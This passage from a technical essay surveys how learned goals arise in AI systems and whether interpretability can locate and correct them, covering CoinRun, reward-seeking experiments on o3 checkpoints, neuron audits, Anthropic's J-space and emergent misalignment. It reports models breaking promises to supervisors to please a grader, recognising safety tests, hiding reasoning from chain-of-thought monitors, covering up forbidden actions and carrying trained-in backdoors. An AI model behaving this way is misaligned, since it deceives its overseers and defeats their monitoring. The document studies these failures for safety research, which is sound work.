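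McDermott's prototype of April 1979 had about 250 rules and could handle simple orders. By September it had about 750, and he was surprised that special situations had needed twice as much knowledge as the basic task. Six experts then checked its work on 50 real orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. According to *R1 And Beyond* (Polit, 1984), the program had about 1,000 rules when Digital's own staff took over its upkeep, and 2,500 a few years later. The handover took about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon University. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) put the total at 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year, or some 60 a week. XCON still performed well, but Digital's engineers found it harder and harder to change.

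A set of 6,200 rules contains about 19 million pairs, although R1's division into subtasks kept most pairs from ever competing. *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* (Yen, Juang and MacGregor, 1991) traced much of the maintenance trouble to rules with poorly specified functions, which an engineer could read and still not know what they were for. Digital designed a new rule language. According to *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993), the company also divided the rules into modules so that maintainers could specialise, because the product knowledge had become too complex for one person. Writing the rules by hand had not been enough to create good intervention points.

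Some of the burden of correcting the system came from how fast the products changed, not from the system's design. Wright and colleagues built a differently structured program for telephone equipment, and some of that equipment changed almost as fast as Digital's products. Any system for this work, trained or hand-written, would have needed constant correction.

### When the target is right and the network learns another

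A trained system can go wrong even if R is exactly what its designers want. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes networks that learn to search for actions that score well by some internal standard, and calls them mesa-optimisers. Outer alignment is the problem of making R match what people want, and inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-optimiser's own objective match R. The usual comparison is human evolution, which selected for descendants but produced people who care about food and love. A planner that calls U at every decision has no second objective of this kind, provided that none of its parts are learned.

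Hubinger and colleagues described their work as speculative. Inner alignment is not a concern if mesa-optimisers are very unlikely to appear in advanced systems. If there is a way to prevent mesa-optimisers, it may be better to design systems that never produce one.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the question of what happens inside the network. Their definition uses only τ, the record of what an agent did. They ask how probable τ would be if the agent were pursuing some reward function,

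p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible reward functions R,

where η(R) is how plausible each R was beforehand. They compare this with p_device(τ), the probability of the same behaviour from a policy that is not optimising anything. An agent shows goal misgeneralisation if it earns little reward in a new environment and p_agent is still the larger. It is competent, but at the wrong thing.

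Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. The researchers then put it in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same points in every training level, and the second was apparently easier to learn.

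An agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident, so a raw success rate can be misleading. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repeat of the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 200 million time steps. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a program that chose randomly among three rightward moves. The small difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

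More varied training largely fixed the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent did much better in the test. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agent learned to collect them anywhere. But this fix requires designers to know which two goals both fit the training data. In CoinRun, the researchers knew because they had set up the ambiguity themselves.

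The CoinRun agent had two named parts, an actor that chose moves and a critic that predicted future reward, but these did not reveal its goal either. Langosco and colleagues found that each part had learned a different substitute for the coin. The actor had learned to move in a particular direction, while the critic had learned to expect reward at a particular location, so an engineer who examined the critic would have been misled about what the agent was pursuing.

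It is also hard to predict which substitute a network will learn. In another of their experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape usually mattered more in their own mazes.

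Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach a coloured shape, most of them with a second stage of training on a different one, and then offered them pairs of objects. They gave each object a score s for each agent and assumed that

P(agent picks A over B) = σ(s_A − s_B)

where σ turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the remaining pairs. The agents thus had fairly consistent preferences that nothing in their training had asked for. Preferences from the first stage also survived the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. By the fourth test for an intervention point this persistence is welcome, but it protects an unwanted goal as well as a wanted one. The hopeful part is that a simple model of an agent's training history could predict its later choices quite well.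 These are tiny agents with a dozen possible targets, so it is hard to know how far the method will stretch.

### Learned goals in language models

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) applies the CoinRun design to language models. The correct answer to every multiple-choice question in the training set was A. The answer key contained no errors, but the models learned to choose answers by position. Their behaviour also changed on data outside the training set. The paper compares this change with emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour on unrelated inputs.

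A capable model can learn a much more general substitute, doing whatever the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves identically to a well-aligned one as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Telling the model in its prompt that the grader rewards something else is an unreliable test, since the model may recognise that it is being tested.

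The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that prefers honesty, and the other set reversed the two. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. For a late o3 checkpoint, the copy trained on documents in which the grader rewards finishing broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap between the two copies grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training.

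The pattern held across 14 coding evaluations that used harmless preferences, such as double quotation marks. Later checkpoints increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers. Training had much less effect when the conflict was between two parties other than the grader. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preferences by 33 percentage points on average, and a version trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86.

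These o3 checkpoints came from a training run for capabilities, without safety training, so the numbers do not describe the model that OpenAI released. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents also reduced promise-breaking to well below its original rate, probably because they drew attention to honesty. The difference between the two copies' rates is therefore more informative than either rate alone. The method measures how much a model's beliefs about the grader affect its behaviour, but not whether the model treats approval as an end in itself or as a means to something else.

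Even so, this is better evidence for a distinct problem with learned goals than CoinRun was. CoinRun's designers could add levels where the coin was not at the end. In a language model's training, every added example is also graded, and a model that correctly predicts the grader's judgments will score well on all of them. More varied examples may therefore fail to separate the two goals.

H59 did something similar when it took credit for discoveries it had not made. Lenat found this by monitoring a single rule. Højmark and colleagues had to fine-tune matched copies of a model and collect about 300 samples for each condition, and their results showed how the model behaves but not which part of it to change.

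### Whether a written goal is a place to intervene

In the dosing planner, an engineer can easily find and edit the weight w. No other part supplies it, and it keeps its value until someone edits it. Changing it without unintended effects is harder, because raising w from 1 to 1.25 cuts the proposed dose by a fifth for every patient. An engineer who wants lower doses only for frail patients has to add a new term and decide who counts as frail. To make the right edit, the engineer also has to know how much pain relief a given side effect is worth, and access to the formula doesn't provide that knowledge.

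R1 shows how much has to be written down even in a narrow field. Although Digital supported 420 components for the machine and human experts could check any configuration, special cases still tripled the number of rules. Lenat thought "any 100-page model of the real world" was bound to be incomplete. Human values cover far more situations than a parts catalogue or a war game, and people disagree about them. A utility function meant to state them would almost certainly leave out something important, and a powerful planner would then optimise for what it did include.

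The case for learning values from data starts from the fact that people can often recognise a bad result that they could not have ruled out in advance. McDermott relied on this. He showed R1's configurations to experts, they found a mistake, and in explaining it they usually brought up knowledge that they had not mentioned before. He then had to turn it into rules by hand. Training on human feedback removes that last step. People compare two answers, A and B, and developers train a second network, the reward model r, so that

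P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

This applies the formula Brown and Young used for their agents' preferences to those of people. Nobody has to explain why A is better, and the reward model can learn thousands of exceptions that no one would have thought to list. If the main danger is a badly written target, learning the target has an advantage over writing it by hand.

It helps less with the other failures in this section. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* points out that feedback may reward the appearance of correctness, and in a long task a small error in the learned objective can affect many actions before anyone notices. Process reward models, which score each step of an answer instead of only its end, catch some errors earlier. The evidence for them comes mainly from mathematics and does not show that they would detect an agent with the wrong objective. Developers also train models on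 written principles, a method called constitutional AI. A principle is as easy to edit as w, but the edit takes effect only after more training, and someone then has to check what the network learned.

Knowing what people want may not be enough either. In the promise experiment, the late o3 checkpoint learned from the documents what the company's leadership preferred, and it often acknowledged the conflict in its written reasoning. It usually broke the promise anyway when it believed the grader would reward this.

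A modular system can also learn its values from data. Engineers could put the reward model r into a planner in place of U, and some proposed designs have a separate cost module for this purpose. Engineers would then know where the goal is in the system and could replace it without retraining everything else. They would still have trouble interpreting what r had learned, and a planner that searches hard for high scores will find r's mistakes, much as EURISKO found the flaw in the crew rule.

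## Whether the parts of a trained network can be read

The argument from the bitter lesson assumes that a trained network has no parts that match the behaviours people want to correct. But training might give individual neurons specific functions, even though the network's designers don't. If so, an engineer could look for the neurons that lower the doses of one insurer's patients, or those that make a reward model prefer flattery. Until recently, most interpretability researchers thought that individual neurons were the wrong parts to study, but in 2026 several groups published evidence that this view was too pessimistic. The evidence bears on the first test for an intervention point, which is whether an engineer can find the function there.

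### Why researchers gave up on neurons

To find out what a neuron does, researchers usually collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for something they have in common. Often they found nothing. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it appears to have several unrelated functions. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), recalls how poor the results looked in 2023. Anthropic researchers scored the neurons of a small language model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0 because the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata had started at OpenAI counted only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable, even on its most generous measure.

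The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by overlapping them. Each concept gets a direction, which is a pattern of activation across several neurons, and the directions share the same neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with five concepts in two neurons. In a tidy version of the example, the activations of neurons A and B are the two axes of a graph, and the concepts sit at the corners of a regular pentagon:

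v_k = (cos 72k°, sin 72k°), for k = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4

If corner 0 stands for "dog", corner 1 for "apple" and corner 2 for "heart", neuron A has an activation of 1 for dog, 0.31 for apple and corner 4, and −0.81 for heart and corner 3. Someone who studied neuron A alone would find that it fires for three unrelated things.

A later layer can still separate the concepts. It computes a score for dog by multiplying the two activations by the two coordinates of the dog direction and adding the results. The score is 1 if dog is present, cos 72° = 0.31 if one of dog's neighbours on the pentagon is present instead, and cos 144° = −0.81 if it is one of the other two concepts. If the layer subtracts 0.31 from every concept's score and sets negative results to zero, only the concept that is present still has a positive score.

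The scheme fails when two concepts that are not neighbours appear together. The arrows for dog and heart add up to a short arrow that points at apple, so apple scores 0.62, while dog and heart score only 0.19 each. After the subtraction, the layer wrongly detects apple and misses both dog and heart.

This overlap causes few errors if concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time. Suppose each of the five appears in 1% of inputs, independently of the others. Clashes like the one between dog and heart then occur in about 0.05% of inputs. A network that reserved each neuron for one concept would have to drop three of the five and would miss a concept in about 3% of inputs. If each concept appeared in half of all inputs, two or more would appear together in 81% of them, and the overlapping code would be almost useless.

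Directions in a large network can also overlap much less than those in the pentagon. In a running state of 4,096 numbers, two randomly chosen directions typically overlap by about 1/√4096, or 0.016, compared with 0.31 between neighbours on the pentagon.

Superposition would make it harder to find a particular function in a network. Cammarata compares a network with superposition to a knot that could have folded in many almost equally good ways. Which concepts share a neuron would then be almost arbitrary, and identifying one of them would reveal nothing about the others.

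### Sparse autoencoders and their weaknesses

If concepts overlap, a second network might be able to separate them again. This is the purpose of the sparse autoencoder, the tool Goodfire used to split a training text into mathematics and pirate talk. It takes a list of activations x and computes

f = max(0, W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

where f has many more entries than x. Each entry of f is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to make this sum small:

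‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding x from the features. The second, weighted by λ, keeps most features at zero on any one input. For the pentagon, x would have two entries and f would have five. Without being given the concepts in advance, a successful autoencoder would find the five corners and set every entry of c to about −0.31, reproducing the detection rule from the example.

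Real activations are much harder to rebuild than a pentagon. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a language model's running state at one layer with the reconstruction x̂ usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. This was easy to miss because papers tended to report losses on a linear scale, where a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as one from 4.5 to 5.0 but is much worse. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, agreed with the point but said the conversion into computation was hard to do accurately. Tracing a whole chain of reasoning requires autoencoders at several layers at once, which may make the predictions even worse.

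*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists further problems with autoencoders. A larger autoencoder may split one concept among several features. A narrow feature may also absorb some of the cases that belong to a broader one, leaving unexplained gaps in the broader feature. Following a model through training takes extra computation, because the autoencoder has to be updated as the model changes. Methods that learn from labelled examples often do better than autoencoders at detecting or steering a particular concept.

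For an engineer, the most serious of these problems is that the features do not fully reconstruct x. The part they leave out could contain an unwanted function, and a search through the features would not find it.

### The return to neurons

The 2026 studies went back to the neurons themselves. In the language models they examined, a neuron in a feed-forward layer computes its activation from the running state x as

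a(x) = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

and then adds a(x)w to the running state. The lists of numbers g, u and w come from training. SiLU(z) is close to zero when z is strongly negative and close to z when z is large, so the first factor works as a gate. When the gate is open, the sign of the second factor decides whether the neuron adds its fixed pattern w or subtracts it. A neuron can therefore have one job when its activation is positive and another when it is negative. Cammarata calls the two sides poles and counts them separately.

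In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4% are not yet understood. These figures depend on how many of the weaker activations the auditor examines. One neuron, for example, fires strongly on text about the Titanic and weakly on text about other voyages and steam engines. The auditing tool also listed unrelated jobs for this neuron, but in many of these cases the neuron was detecting that "boat" was about to come next, which the tool missed because it looked only at the preceding words.

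Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing and branches out to related things during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic, but a researcher can trace how one led to the other.

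The essay's best evidence against superposition comes from image models. InceptionV1, which early interpretability researchers studied closely, had almost no readable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. Across versions that differed 300-fold in size, the smaller ones had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had neurons for particular cars. If a shortage of neurons caused unrelated concepts to share neurons, the smallest versions should have mixed unrelated concepts the most.

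Cammarata's numbers for language models depend largely on the judgement of the people and tools that inspect the neurons. In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), who include Cammarata, use tests that depend less on judgement. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For every token, they kept the most active 7.8% of the neurons in the experts the router chose and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. Bushnaq's warning applies here too, since a few per cent of loss can correspond to a large difference in training computation, but the result suggests that most of what a neuron contributes comes from the minority of tokens on which it fires strongly.

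To find out what those strong firings do, the researchers traced which earlier neurons set off each neuron and which later ones used its output, then grouped the firings into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron that normally handles Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

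### Descriptions that software writes

A large model has far too many neurons for people to study one by one, so researchers use language models to describe them. In a typical procedure, which Arora and colleagues used, one language model proposes 20 descriptions of a neuron. A second model, the simulator, uses each description to predict how strongly the neuron will fire on each token of some text. The researchers then keep the description that gives the best predictions.

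Tigges and colleagues let AI agents run experiments on a neuron before describing it, and then tested the descriptions. Using only the description, a judge model could distinguish passages in which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted simulated activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The descriptions could also be used to write new texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

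The 95% figure is the least informative of the three. The one-word description "Colorado" would separate texts about Colorado from random text, but it would not show whether the neuron also fires on texts about Utah. The simulation is a harder test because it requires predicting how strongly the neuron fires at every token, and it repaired only about three quarters of the repairable damage.

A description of when a neuron fires may also leave out what it does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B that fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". The automated description covered only the inputs and did not mention the name.

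Shone and Dunlap, who work with Anthropic, therefore looked at what each neuron contributes to the output. They checked their readings by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. The first finding does not rule out that a neuron contributes one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another.

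The researchers also confirmed one part of the older view, because they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Most of these neurons represented something related to the fact, so an engineer can find where the model stores it, but it will be spread across several neurons rather than in one place.

Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in finding networks readable. Agreement from researchers at Anthropic, and from Arora's group at the research organisation Transluce and Stanford University, is therefore stronger evidence than another Goodfire audit would be.

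### From readable neurons to a located function

An engineer who wants to correct a behaviour starts from the behaviour and needs to find the neurons responsible. Arora and colleagues did this for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They used pairs of sentence openings such as "The parents", which calls for "are", and "The parent", which calls for "is". Their measure m was the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one. For each neuron v, they estimated its influence on m as

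influence of v = (change in v's activation between the two openings) × (slope of m with respect to v)

They calculated the slope on a simplified copy of the model, with the non-linear steps replaced by linear ones that match them on the given sentence. This took one pass through the network instead of the standard method's ten.

The neurons with the most influence form a circuit, the small part of a network that carries out a task. To test a circuit C, the researchers fixed every other neuron at its average activation and ran the original model on new sentences:

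faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the result for the whole model and m(∅) is the result with all the neurons fixed. If the preference for the right verb is 5 points in the whole model, 4.5 in the circuit alone, and 0 in the fully fixed model, the faithfulness is 0.9. The researchers also fixed the circuit and left everything else running, which should make the preference disappear.

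About 200 of some 460,000 neurons passed both checks almost perfectly, and about 100 were enough to control the model's choice of verb. Neurons had looked much worse than sparse autoencoders for this purpose in earlier studies, partly because those studies measured the output of the whole feed-forward layer, where the neurons' contributions have already been added together. Measuring the neurons before this step made the circuits about a hundred times smaller.

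The researchers then traced how the model works out the capital of the state that contains Dallas, which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Their software found 257 influential neurons, and they picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. The 23 neurons fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Turning a group's activations up or down changed the answer for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state. In most of 50 similar questions, adjusting one neuron in the "say a capital" group made the model name the state instead of its capital.

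Trained networks pass the first test for functions like these, but the explanation is incomplete. It covers 23 neurons, fewer than a tenth of those the software found. Describing how neurons work together is also harder than listing them. For verb agreement, a circuit with more than 80% faithfulness needed around 100,000 connections between neurons. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

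The method depends on a contrast the engineer supplies. In the hospital, the engineer could prepare pairs of records that differ only in the insurer's name and look for the neurons that affect the dose. This should find neurons that respond to the name, but it would miss any that respond to the patient's address as a proxy for the insurer, unless the engineer thought to vary the address too.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning. The comparison helped an auditor find backdoors and other hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into test models. An engineer who has an earlier, clean version of a model can therefore look for a fault without knowing what it is, but no such version exists for behaviour that formed gradually during pre-training. Shone and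 Dunlap also selected neurons by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. These neurons did better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. When they read the neurons of models that were supposed to have had knowledge removed, most of the removal methods appeared to have hidden it instead.

### Larger models and more complicated behaviour

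The 2.9% result came from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the group inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Six were mixtures of experts, and the other 17 were dense models, which use all their neurons on every token. The group allowed each model's loss to rise by at most 2.9% and measured how many neurons the model had to keep.

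| Family of dense models | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models had so many more neurons that the number needed still rose. The pattern resembles Canale's findings on correction, where the total burden often grew more slowly than the model. Fitting the same kind of power law to the smallest and largest models in each family gives an exponent of about 0.66 for Gemma 3 and 0.24 for Granite. Two models per family are too few to predict what happens at a trillion parameters.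 Cammarata reports finding similarly readable neurons in models of that size, including Kimi K3, but readability does not measure how many neurons are in use.

The group also found that Goodfire's measurement was too favorable to its model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. One expert in the model runs on every token, and Tigges and colleagues had left it intact and didn't count it. With that expert included, the same procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the figure to 12%.

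A second criticism, which applies to mixtures of experts in general, is that neurons inside an expert may look selective because the router sends that expert only certain tokens. In two other models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering program instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. It has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, in which the choice of expert depends much less on the token. The group also has not tested Cammarata's 90% estimate, so its title overstates its evidence. Its results challenge the claim that few neurons matter at a time, but not the claim that each neuron is readable.

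The growing number of neurons is a moderate problem for automated reading. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, but software has to describe each one only once. Working out how about 286,000 of them combine on a given token is much harder, and has to be repeated for every new text.

Behaviour that matters for alignment may depend mostly on such combinations. In the o3 checkpoint that broke a promise when it believed the grader would reward this, a researcher might find neurons for promises, graders and rewards, each with an accurate description. An honest model would probably have them too, because it needs them to understand the task. The two models would differ in how those neurons affect the decision to keep the promise, and nobody has yet traced a disposition of this kind through a large model the way Arora and colleagues traced the steps from Dallas to Austin. On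 the first test, the evidence is good for grammar, facts and short chains of inference, but weak for goals.

### A division of labour that nobody designed

Structures larger than neurons may be easier to relate to a model's decisions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, presents evidence that training produced one such structure, a global workspace, in its Claude models. The name comes from a theory of the human brain in which many specialised processes run in parallel outside awareness, and a small amount of information enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. Anthropic invited several experts to comment on the work, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory.

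The researchers looked for the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. For each layer ℓ, they calculated how a small change in the running state h would affect the final layer, at the same token or a later one, and averaged this over a thousand texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Multiplying J_ℓ by the matrix that turns the final state into scores for words gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. The direction for "spider" makes the model, on average, more likely to say "spider" at some point. Averaging over many texts picks out words the model could say if the occasion arose, as well as those it is about to say. About 25 of these directions are active at a time, together accounting for at most a tenth of the variation in the running state. The researchers call this part of the state the J-space.

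When the researchers asked a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appeared in the J-space, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the spider direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Over 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

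To test whether the J-space had a special role, the researchers split a model's full representation of a concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variation. In a test where the model had to think of something and then name it, swapping the inside part brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the outside part.

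Other tasks did not depend on the J-space. The researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space. The model then said the language was French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The researchers also removed the ten most active J-space directions at each token, across a range of layers. The heaviest version of this removal reduced accuracy on questions with a hidden step to nearly zero, but the model still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Accuracy on arithmetic word problems fell much less if the model could write out its steps.

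This division between flexible reasoning and routine processing is real, and no one designed it, but it does not amount to a set of modules. The researchers say they have no evidence that the processing outside the J-space consists of separate units with specific functions, and many parts of the network read from and write to the J-space itself. Swaps also failed in a sizeable minority of cases, and the method covers only concepts that correspond to a single token.

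The J-space is more useful to inspect than most single neurons because it shows some of what a model is considering when it acts. In a model trained to write malicious code, the words "secretly" and "trick" appeared there. During some safety tests, "fake" and "fictional" appeared, which suggests that the model had recognised the test. Removing those concepts sometimes brought out harmful behaviour that the model had otherwise withheld. This partly addresses the worry that a model may behave well only while being tested.

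Monitoring the J-space might not reveal the hospital's problem. In another experiment, models tracked the width of a line of text to break it at the right place, but the count did not appear in the J-space unless someone asked for it. A network that had learned from thousands of old prescriptions to give one insurer's patients lower doses might do so just as automatically, and an engineer monitoring the J-space would then see nothing unusual.

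### Why two laboratories stopped trying to read everything

As this evidence accumulated, two leading interpretability teams gave up full reverse-engineering as their main aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team now picks problems that stand in the way of making advanced AI go well, prefers those where its skills give it an advantage, and judges its progress by experiment. It had earlier reported negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. Nanda knew the older programme well when he changed direction, since his analysis of the small arithmetic network is one of the best examples of complete reverse-engineering.

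Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main long-term aim had been to decompose models into interpretable components and describe how these interact. The team now concentrates on work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and it also studies what models do at levels of description other than their smallest components.

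Lindsey's reasons concern urgency more than failure. Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions their developers had forbidden. Investigators of such incidents need to know what the model was "thinking" at the time. Developers have often relied on the chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes out before its answer, but it is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic therefore wants monitors that read a model's internal activations directly.

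The change of priorities is weak evidence that networks are unreadable, since Anthropic published Shone and Dunlap's more optimistic results only ten days before the announcement. It is better evidence about how much of a network engineers need to read for safety work. A monitor for deception or test awareness has to find one kind of signal, and it can be useful even if nobody understands the rest of the network. Engineers would need something much closer to a complete account of the network to show that it contains no other unwanted function, and both teams have stopped pursuing such an account as their main goal.

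## Changing one behaviour without changing others

Finding the neurons behind a harmful behaviour satisfies only the first of the four tests for an intervention point. The other three require that changing those neurons leaves other functions intact, that no other part of the network supplies the same function, and that further training doesn't move the function elsewhere. Ordinary trained networks do worse on these three tests than on the first, though the results depend heavily on the behaviour and the method.

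### Insecure code and malicious answers

The best-known side effect of fine-tuning is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues, who named the effect in 2025, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave people. The original model gave none. In one control experiment, the users in the training examples said they needed insecure code for a security class. A model trained on those examples did not become misaligned, so the flawed code alone could not have been the cause.

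Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated questions in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and paired them with correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on wrong answers in any of the fields, but not after fine-tuning on correct ones. When a user asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its first three suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money.

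Fine-tuning had the same effect on versions of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so it was not just eroding that training. Reinforcement learning also produced the effect, even though a grader returns only one number per answer, which is very little information for teaching a model a malicious character. Wang and colleagues therefore suspected that the training was drawing on something the model had already learned.

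To find out what it was, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer. They compared each feature's average strength before and after fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 that had risen most. Then they tested each of these by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction v to the running state h at every token:

h ← h + αv

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. Ten features made the original GPT-4o misaligned when α was positive and made the misaligned models behave better when α was negative. The strongest, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several of the others respond to sarcasm. The rise in the toxic persona feature separated all the misaligned models in the study from all the aligned ones.

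The researchers' explanation is that the model learns many characters from its pre-training text, and that strengthening a malicious one is an easy way to make wrong answers more likely. Suppose the model's usual character writes insecure code 5% of the time and a malicious one 90% of the time, and let w be the weight of the malicious character:

P(insecure code) = 0.05(1 − w) + 0.9w

Raising w from 0.01 to 0.5 increases the probability from about 6% to 47.5%, which lowers the training loss considerably. If the malicious character also gives harmful answers to 40% of unrelated questions, the model now does so for 20% of them. Training could instead have lowered the loss by making the usual character worse at secure programming and changing nothing else.

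Later work mostly supports this account. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) collects evidence that separately trained models converge on almost the same direction and that researchers can trace the relevant directions back to pre-training. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that fine-tuning shifted only 7 to 27% of features, and a small fraction of those accounted for most of the total shift. Features for jailbreak requests, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play grew stronger, while those for refusal, empathy, crisis response and the model's identity as an assistant grew weaker. But most of the features that shifted furthest had no obvious connection with alignment and concerned things such as conversation structure.

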